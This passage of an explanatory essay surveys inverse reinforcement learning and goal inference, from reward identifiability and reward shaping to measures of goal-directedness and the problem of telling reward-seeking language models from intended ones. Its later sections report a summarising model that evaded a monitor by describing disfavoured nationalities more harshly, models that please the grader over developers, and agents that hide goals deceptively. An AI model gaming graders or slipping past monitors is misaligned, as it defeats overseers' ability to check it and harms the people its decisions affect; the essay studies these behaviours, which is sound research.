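An observer who can freely redesign the environment can recover the agent's whole reward function. Amin and Singh's procedure assumes she can decide where every action leads, which is a much greater power than moving walls.

1. Put the states in pairs. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and another takes it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values at least as much as the other.
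2. Pair up the eight winners, then the four that win again, then the last two. After four rounds, the best state remains. All the pairs in a round fit into one environment, so each round is one experiment.
3. Find the worst state in the same way, with another four rounds. Set the best state's reward at 1 and the worst state's at 0.
4. In each of the other 14 states, offer the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If the agent gambles, its present state is worth p at most. If it stays, the state is worth at least p.
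5. Repeat the offer, each time setting p in the middle of the range that is still possible for that state.

If a state is worth 0.3 to the agent, the agent will accept the gamble at p = 0.5, refuse it at 0.25 and accept it at 0.375, so the observer learns that the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.375. After seven rounds the range is less than 0.01 wide. The 14 states can share these seven experiments because each state has its own gamble, so the whole procedure takes 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 experiments.

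In general, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. At the same precision, a million states would need about 47 experiments. That figure somewhat understates the work, because each experiment requires the observer to know what the agent would do in every one of the million states.

### Choosing informative mazes

Real experimenters have less power; for example, someone who can only build walls cannot make a step from one corner of a maze lead straight to the opposite corner. For these cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the maze whose least informative possible response would eliminate the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy, but needs somewhat more experiments (by a logarithmic factor). Computing the rule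 exactly is impractical, so in their simulations they compared ten sampled mazes at each step.

They tested the rule on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the other 94 were worth nothing. They set γ to 0.8. The error in the table is the largest mistake about any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the observer chose mazes | Mazes seen | Largest error |
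|---|---|---|
| One maze, best result of many attempts | 1 | more than 5 |
| At random, better of two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is nearly the full value of a minor square, so after 25 random mazes the observer could still miss a minor square entirely. Random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because they resemble each other, while the greedy rule was still improving at the end.

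Villin (2024) chooses environments by regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. For each environment, the observer finds the single policy that would lose least on average, given her current beliefs about the reward function. She then picks the environment where that average loss is greatest. If the same route through a maze is best for every candidate goal, that route has no regret, and she would learn nothing from watching the agent take it.

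Amin and Singh's results depend on strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally in every maze, without needing time to learn the layout of a new one. Its reward function has to stay the same throughout. It also must not behave deceptively, for example by ignoring y whenever the walls move in order to hide that it wants y. A psychologist can build nearly any maze for a mouse, but the mouse will explore and take wrong turns, so it won't meet the assumption of optimal behaviour.

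### Rewards that cancel out

Moving the walls will not remove every ambiguity if rewards attach to transitions, meaning moves from one state to another, instead of to states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can add certain rewards to transitions without changing which policy is best. She first chooses a potential Φ, which can be any assignment of numbers to states. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the new reward function is

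R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters.

In the 3-by-3 grid, the agent loses 1 point on each move and earns 10 at the far corner, where the trip ends. If γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 in the centre and 0 everywhere else, the agent earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points when it enters the centre and loses an extra 10 when it leaves. It leaves one step after it enters, when 10 points are worth only 9, so the two cancel.

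| Route and reward function | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EENN, either function | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 3.85 |
| ENEN, original function | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 3.85 |
| ENEN, with the potential added | −1 | 8 | −11 | 9 | 3.85 |

An agent with the new reward function would act exactly like one that wants only to reach the corner, even though the function, taken literally, describes an agent that loves entering the centre and hates leaving it. The agent would gain nothing by staying in the centre either, because each extra step there earns it 1 point less than before, and over an endless stay those losses add up to the same 10 points.

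Designers add rewards like these, a practice called reward shaping, because they can help a program learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known bugs to added rewards that did not have this form. If the grid gave 9 points for entering the centre but took none away for leaving, the best policy would be to step in and out of the centre forever. They also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling, can alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

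The cancellation depends on the discount factor and on the states the agent passes through, but not on which actions lead where. An experimenter who moves the walls, or even changes what every action does, alters the paths available to the agent. But the potential still changes the total by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state, along every path from that state, so it gives the agent no reason to choose differently.

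Changing the discount factor would expose the difference. If γ fell to 0.5 and the rewards in the table stayed the same, entering the centre would still add 9 points but leaving would take away the equivalent of only 5, so the agent would favour routes through the centre. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that observing behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors is enough to recover that function up to a constant. The result applies to agents with entropy regularisation, which earn a bonus for acting unpredictably and so favour better actions without always choosing them. In practice, an observer can rarely change how much an agent cares about the future.

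Cao and colleagues also prove that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, even at a single discount factor. This is consistent with what I have just described because their rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Amin and Singh avoid the problem similarly, by attaching rewards to states alone. The shaping term depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, so such a reward cannot contain it unless the potential is the same everywhere. In that case the term only adds a constant, which is a change of units.

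The procedure therefore recovers the reward function partly because it excludes the shaped alternatives in advance. That may be reasonable if the observer knows that the agent cares only about where it is. But it rules out goals that also depend on the route, such as reaching a summit by a particular face.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Whether an observer needs to resolve these ambiguities depends on how she will use the answer. Skalse and Abate make this precise for three models of behaviour: optimal choice, the noisy rationality of the previous section, and entropy regularisation. If the agent is noisy or entropy-regularised, an observer who knows its full policy in one environment can work out how its reward function ranks every policy there. She can do this because how often the agent picks a worse action shows how much worse it considers that action to be.

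An optimal agent makes no mistakes, so the observer generally learns which policies are best but not how the rest compare. In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) have the same best policy. But stopping on the middle square is no better than staying on the first under (0, 0, 1), and nearly as good as reaching the end under (0, 0.9, 1). This difference doesn't matter for copying the agent in the same corridor, but it would if a wall blocked square 3, because only (0, 0.9, 1) would then give the agent a reason to move to square 2.

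Using the inferred reward function in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the agent chooses it over a certain 1 point. The agent may value the red room at 4 points and the blue at 0, or the other way round, since both average 2. If the odds of the red room rise to 90%, the action is worth 3.6 points to an agent that values the red room and 0.4 to one that values the blue. The agent that values the blue room should now take the certain point, but the observer could not tell from its earlier behaviour which agent she had.

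A small change in the odds can matter, because the rewards may be large. An agent that values the red room at 1,002 points and the blue at −998 also gets 2 on average at even odds. At odds of 51 to 49, the action is worth 22 points to that agent and −18 to one with the values swapped.

The same is true of the discount factor. If the centre of the grid has a potential of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent gains an extra 900 points for entering and loses 1,000 for leaving, and these still cancel at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, however, the penalty for leaving is discounted to 890 points, so an agent trained on that reward function would step in and out of the centre for ever and never go to the corner.

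Skalse and Abate prove that these are not special cases. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, the greatest possible disagreement. For any policy observed in one environment, there are two reward functions that fit it equally well but differ by 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in another environment. This holds for all three models of behaviour and for any change in where actions lead, however slight. It also holds for any change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens.

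These are worst cases, and an observer who has reason to think that no room is worth 1,000 points can do better. She can also watch several agents that share a reward function but act in different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition on the environments. If they meet it, she can recover the reward function up to a constant. But no number of agents is enough if the state includes exogenous variables, which are features that the agents' actions do not affect. For example, an agent that enjoys sunshine cannot act on that preference if it cannot change or escape the weather. The paper also describes situations in which the inferred reward function is good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though it may not be the true one.

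An error in the observer's model of the agent can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate find that inference based on noisy rationality tolerates a wrong value of β, the parameter for how reliably the agent picks better actions, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, she can use the same model for any agent that chooses the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. However, inference that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from that assumption.

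Under any of the three models, if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, they cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one on the scale that runs to 1. Small errors in recording the policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. But the proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and Skalse and Abate suggest that such agents are unlikely.

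### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and that only its goal is hidden. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the opposite case, in which an observer can see how well the agent is doing by its own standard, but not the agent's model of the world, and tries to predict the agent's choices in new circumstances. They assume that the agent picks whatever it expects to work best and that it is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it trained.

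One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to make as many patients recover as possible. During training, 40% of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. The recovery rates are:

| Treatment | Patients at that level (40%) | Other patients (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | all | 1/3 |

Now suppose that doctors deploy the system on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. B may not be the better choice, even though everyone at that level recovered with it in training. The other 60% of patients were never at that level in training, and they may differ in ways that affect their response. Between 40% and 100% of patients might recover if everyone got B, compared with between 20% and 80% if everyone got A.

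The system's belief about B's advantage over A could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both match everything seen in training. A system with the first model expects B to cure 80% of patients and A to cure 20%, so it will choose B. A system with the second expects B to cure 40% and A to cure 80%, so it will choose A. The observer can't tell which system she has. Its behaviour has narrowed the range, which would run from −100 to +100 without any data, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

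She could predict the system's choice if that blood-pressure level had been more common in training. If 90% of the patients in training had been at that level, with the same recovery rates, B would cure at least 90% of all patients and A at most 55%, so any system that had learned this correctly would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that when their condition for ruling out a choice is not met, some model of the world that fits the data would make that choice the best one.

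Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range further, but allowing for errors in what it learned widens it. If its beliefs about the training environment can be off by 10 percentage points in total variation (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions), the range becomes roughly −55 to +88. If the system learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

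Some of the system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group, such as another sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine whether the system believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

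They also consider an observer who is unsure of the goal, because the system may have come to pursue its own notion of recovery, which matches the recorded one only imperfectly. If at least 90% of recorded recoveries also count as recoveries by the system's standard, for every combination of treatment and blood pressure, B's advantage by that standard lies between −64 and +82 points. If the observer doesn't know how the two standards are related, the range is again −100 to +100, and she can predict nothing.

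## Why goal inference needs assumptions about the agent's competence

A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Her moves alone don't show which. Bayesian goal inference and inverse reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming in advance how competently the agent acts, for example that it always chooses the best action or that it makes occasional random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without any such assumption, an observer could infer nothing about the goal, even if the observer knew what the agent would do in every possible situation.

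The usual assumptions about competence don't fit people well, because human mistakes follow patterns. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. An observer who expected only random mistakes might conclude that people whose numbers ended in higher digits liked chocolate more.

### Planners and reward functions

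Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R states what the agent wants, and the planner p turns this into behaviour. The planner covers everything about the agent's competence, including its skill and its biases. Together they produce the policy:

p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the agent's policy, π. Every reward function is compatible with π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

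In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that beats every hand he could hold except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She could fold and let him take the money, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards. Perhaps she wants to win and has judged from the cards that Bob is probably beaten. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two goals are opposites.

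Three other explanations fit any behaviour whatever. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate pairs. For Alice's call they are:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Alice wants nothing and calls anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the higher immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
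| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lower immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails |

The anti-greedy pair reverses both the greedy planner and its reward function, so the two reversals cancel out. All three pairs extend to the rest of Alice's poker. For instance, the greedy pair's reward function can give 1 point in every situation for whatever she would do there.

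What an observer can infer about Alice's goal from her call depends on how competent they assume she is. Her reward function can favour calling or folding, and her planner can choose the favoured action, choose the other one, always call, or always fold. Her call rules out four of these eight combinations. Of the four that remain, two have a reward function that favours calling and two have one that favours folding, so an observer who thought all four planners equally likely would learn nothing about what she wants.

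Suppose instead that the observer is 70% sure Alice takes the better action, and assigns 10% probability to each of the other planners. The observer then expects her to call with 80% probability if her goal favours calling and 20% if it favours folding, so a call is 4-to-1 evidence that her goal favours calling. Alice's action is the same as before, and the evidence differs only because the observer's view of her competence has changed.

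Watching Alice in more situations would not solve the problem, because her policy already covers every situation and the degenerate pairs fit it in all of them. Amin and Singh could recover a reward function by moving an agent between environments, but only because they assumed it would act optimally in each.

An assistant that acted on the wrong reward function could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which measures harm as regret, or lost reward. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would give it at least half the greatest possible regret.

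### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program. Their argument has four steps:

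1. Any pair that fits the behaviour gives the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore never much more complex than the pair.
2. A short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. "Follow this policy and set all rewards to 0" is enough for one of them.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
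4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to describe human biases in detail, such as why the effect of the irrelevant digits is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

If the reasonable pair took 20 bits more than a degenerate one, the prior would make it about a million times less probable.

The informal theorem also implies that any reasonable pair has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward function, because reversing both parts adds only two minus signs. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who sensibly pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite but consistently acts against that desire.

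The theorem depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take only short programs. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but most ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition.

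The fourth step is the weakest, and they present it as a conjecture. They support it by noting that Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that thinkers have spent millennia looking for a simple theory of human rationality. But even if a description of human rationality has to be long, it may still be part of the shortest program that produces human behaviour. If people have a goal and a flawed planner in their heads, the simplest program for their behaviour might consist of those two parts.

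A similar argument would also seem to cause problems for physics. One could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add a law that does nothing, yet physicists still make progress by preferring simple laws. So the fourth step may well be wrong. Even if it is, the reasonable pair would be only a few bits simpler than the degenerate ones, and its reversed version would be almost as simple.

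Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If programs also count as more complex when they run slowly, the planner that ignores rewards still does well, because it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but an observer could still meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

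### Assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. She cannot get these from behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias.

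People still routinely judge each other's goals, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, but do not explain where these come from. One source may be the expectation that others act efficiently, which infants seem to have before their first birthday, but adults must also have some idea of which mistakes are typical.

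An observer who could look inside Alice's head might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants the money, but only by assuming that labels such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same difficulty about attempts to find goals inside neural networks, because the results depend on how the researcher interprets the internal states.

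The choice of assumptions matters for any system that both infers what people want and influences them. Suppose a program shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. They may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have got them to act against what they wanted, and the purchase fits both explanations. A program that gives even a little weight to the first explanation may score higher on its own objective by manipulating people into wanting things that are easy to provide.

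### Goals that fit any behaviour

If Alice's goal is to do exactly what she does, she cannot fail. A goal can sensibly include some of the means, as when a mountaineer wants to reach the summit by climbing. But if a goal can include every action the agent takes, any behaviour perfectly fulfils some goal, and attributing that goal to the agent adds nothing to a record of its actions.

This point is central to a dispute about advanced AI. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a rational agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and maximised the utility it could expect on average. An agent that doesn't act this way can lose out by its own standards. Suppose it would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. A trader could repeat these swaps until the agent ran out of pennies. Some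 people inferred that a very intelligent AI system would have no such weaknesses, and so would pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that any policy at all maximises some utility function. Take

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches gets the maximum value from this function at every step, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal in the ordinary sense, so knowing only that a system maximises some expected utility doesn't show that it has a goal. However, Shah agreed that nobody would build such agents, and expected a system that explicitly represents its utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

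The construction works because the utility function can depend on the whole history and on the action itself. If utility depends only on states, some behaviour fits no preference between them. Suppose an agent in a corridor of two squares keeps stepping back and forth, although it could stay where it is. Since it leaves each square for the other, it cannot prefer either one and must value them equally. But restricting utility to states would also rule out goals that really do depend on history.

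Critics of Shah's post mostly accept its logic. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests what that connection might be. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others without excluding any, and it concerns what an agent actually prefers as well as what an onlooker could say it prefers.

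Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An onlooker could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it would rather keep the money, it has a reason to change. Similarly, one couple may sit in a parked car because they like it there, and another because they cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off eventually.

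Grace guesses that agents become more goal-directed as they resolve internal conflicts, because they stop wasting effort working against themselves. It is unclear how strong this pressure is, and people still make incoherent choices after a very long history. Training could add to the pressure, since a designer who rewards results will tend to eliminate an agent that trades in circles, even if its behavior fits some utility function. However, that argument relies on facts about how people build AI systems, and Shah's point was that those facts do not follow from coherence alone.

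### Goals as a way to predict

The main answer to the problem of trivial goals is that attributing a goal to a system must help us predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that this usefulness justifies attributing both goals and beliefs. He called predicting a system this way the intentional stance, in contrast to the physical stance, where we predict a system from its physical workings.

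Describing an agent by its goal can take fewer bits than listing its moves. Suppose an agent on the 10-by-10 grid always takes a shortest route to the far corner. Listing its move from each of the other 99 squares, with four possible directions, takes 198 bits. Naming one of 100 squares as its goal takes about 7 bits, not counting the instructions for finding a shortest route, which work for any goal. The goal doesn't determine which way the agent goes on the 81 squares where north and east are equally good, so predicting every move takes another 81 bits, for a total of about 88. If someone then puts up a wall, the list may be useless, but we can still predict from the goal that the agent will go round.

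In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical version of the intentional stance, in which an observer attributes to a system both a goal and a belief about its environment. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of achieving the goal at least once, assuming the belief is true. They prove that for every deterministic policy, there is an attribution under which that policy is the only best one. For example, the observer can attribute to the system the belief that it will have no chance of success if it ever acts differently from how it actually does.

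If a permissible attribution fits a system now, an updated version will still fit as the system gains experience, provided that the system updates its beliefs as though it has not yet succeeded. Suppose the system needs to succeed only once. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and should press A to succeed again, and a 10% chance that it has failed and should press B. It should press B, because its choice matters only if it has failed.

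Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework does not yet capture this difference, because it has no way to rank permissible attributions. They suspect that a solution will have to account for limits on an agent's abilities, such as its memory.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Prediction can provide a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a goal and a range of hypothetical agents that pursue it with different degrees of competence. They pick the one that best predicts the real agent's actions and compare it with random guessing. In words, the formula is:

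goal-directedness = average log-probability of the agent's actions under the best-fitting pursuer of the goal − average log-probability under random choice.

The hypothetical agents follow the noisy-rationality formula, and the observer fits β to the behaviour instead of assuming a value for it. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the two averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so it scores 0.19. At 60% it would score only 0.02, and if it always went towards the cheese it would score the maximum, 0.69.

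A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, which describes an agent that favours worse actions, so a perfect failure is as predictable as a perfect success. They argue that neither result is likely to be an accident, and note that one could give such agents a negative score. But an observer cannot tell from the score whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants it and always goes the wrong way. This is the reversed pair again, and the observer has to settle it by assuming that mice are too competent to go the wrong way every time.

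The measure also favours narrow goals. Suppose an agent on the 3-by-3 grid always takes the route ENEN. At each step it can try any of the four directions, and it stays put if it hits the edge. A random agent would follow ENEN once in 256 trips. The scores are:

| Goal | Probability of ENEN under the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 1/6 | 3.75 |
| Reach it by way of the centre | 1/4 | 4.16 |
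| Follow ENEN exactly | 1 | 5.55 |

The goal of doing exactly what the agent did gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest leaving the agent's actions out of the goal, or penalising complicated goals. Leaving out the actions is not enough on this grid. If the four squares that ENEN enters are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in turn, every other sequence of four moves earns fewer points than ENEN, even though the rewards depend only on the squares.

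Something similar happened in their experiments, which used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy scored lower for that goal, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better.

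As with habits, the remedy is to watch the agent in new circumstances, such as when it starts from another square, where "follow ENEN exactly" no longer predicts anything. MacDermott and colleagues' score covers only the conditions in which the observer collected her data. They suggest that interventions might help separate true goals from those that only happened to fit the data.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it. If it does, learned habit is the better explanation. They think similar questions about the beliefs and goals of language models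 are difficult at best and may have no determinate answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well can also serve a bad goal.

### Predicting an agent and helping it

Prediction only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It counts against explanations that just list actions, because a list is long and does not extend to cases outside it. But a degenerate pair need not contain a list. Suppose the shortest description of an agent's policy is "take a shortest route to the corner". The greedy pair can then use the goal "do whatever that description implies", which takes only a few more bits and makes the same predictions in every case, including after someone moves a wall. The pair in which the agent wants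 to avoid the corner but always does the opposite of what its goal requires also makes the same predictions.

This hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the agent. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the theorem, draws a comparison with two physical theories that agree on every possible observation. It would make no practical difference which theory was true, but with preferences it can make a great difference. An assistant that tries to give people what they want will help them if it has the right pair and work against them if it has the reversed one, although both pairs predict their behaviour equally well.

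An observer who wants to help still has to assume something about the agent's competence, and what she can infer depends on what she assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent has no regret, which roughly means that its average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, she can generally recover its preferred action in each state but not how it ranks the others. If she assumes noisy rationality, she can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visited each state. But a perfectly noisy-rational agent has to know exactly how good every action is before it chooses, and people rarely know this.

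## Telling apart goals that look the same in a language model's training

Training rewards a language model's behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Developers therefore may not know what a model's goals are, even though they designed the training that gave it whatever goals it has. They may still not know after running the model thousands of times on the same task, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, measuring its internal activity and retraining a copy to see what changes.

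In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests. Write a(g, x) for what a model with goal g does on task x. If

a(g₁, x) = a(g₂, x) for every training task x,

the two goals earn the same score every time, so the scores give training no reason to favour either. Which one the model acquires has to depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn.

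### Coins, hospitals and loan applications

The best-known example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, which Langosco and colleagues described in *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Its training had rewarded running right as much as pursuing the coin, and the difference between the two goals appeared only when the researchers moved the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues compare the agent, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), to a medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

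In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks, then tested them in over 250 environments unlike those used in training. They found that salient features of the environment drove how the agents generalised. This gives a developer some basis for guessing which of two goals an agent has acquired when both fit its training, although what is salient to the agent may not be salient to a person.

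Smith and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in a language model that summarised loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The experimenters had biased the data so that training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people more harshly, and either would earn the same score. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

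### When the rival goal is the score itself

Developers can solve the coin problem by putting the coin in different places during training, because the reward moves with it. This doesn't work if the rival goal is to please the grader, because the reward always comes from the grader.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, and on 980 of them the grader rewards what the developers want. A model that always does what the developers want scores 980, while one that always does what the grader rewards scores 1,000. If the developers correct the other 20 tasks, both models score 1,000. Improving the grader can therefore remove the advantage of pleasing it, but cannot make pleasing it a disadvantage. (A model that misjudged the grader would lose points, but further training usually reduces such mistakes.)

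Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can score highly without representing reward at all, so high scores alone don't make it reward-seeking. The tendency can also vary by setting. For example, a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

Training on more kinds of task may even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose developers spread 10,000 training attempts evenly over 10 environments. If a trick works in only one environment, the model can practice it in 1,000 attempts, but it can practice working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000. With 1,000 environments, it can practice the trick in only 10 attempts.

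*Physics of RL* makes a similar argument using a mathematical toy model. In the model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

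But reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works in many environments. Arithmetic does too, and so does finding out what the user wants and doing it. Varied training favours general strategies over tricks that work in only a few environments, but it favours reward-seeking over helpfulness only if some of the environments reward something the developers did not want, like the 20 faulty tasks. Still, in inverse reinforcement learning an observer can learn more about an agent's goal by varying its environment, whereas a developer who varies a model's training may also be changing the goal.

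### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader and the developers agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developers each wanted.

They used synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of memos, news articles, transcripts and other texts that take some claim for granted, and the model under study then trains on them. In one comparison, the documents for the first copy of the model implied that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with a compact expression, called a comprehension, while users prefer explicit loops. The documents for the second copy reversed the two preferences. About 4,600 documents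 conveyed the grader's preference, and about as many conveyed the users'. The documents left out any description of how a model behaves, because the copies might have imitated it.

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a copy uses style f after learning that the grader G prefers f and another party D prefers the alternative. The measure of reward-seeking is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

If a model ignores both parties, the two copies write the same kind of code and the gap is zero. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both about 1 unit.

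The documents describe two parties' preferences because, in early experiments, they described only one party's preference and the models attributed it to everyone else. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Likewise, a model whose goal is to please users might write comprehensions after reading that the grader likes them, because it infers that users do too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

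### Why the beliefs did not go in the prompt

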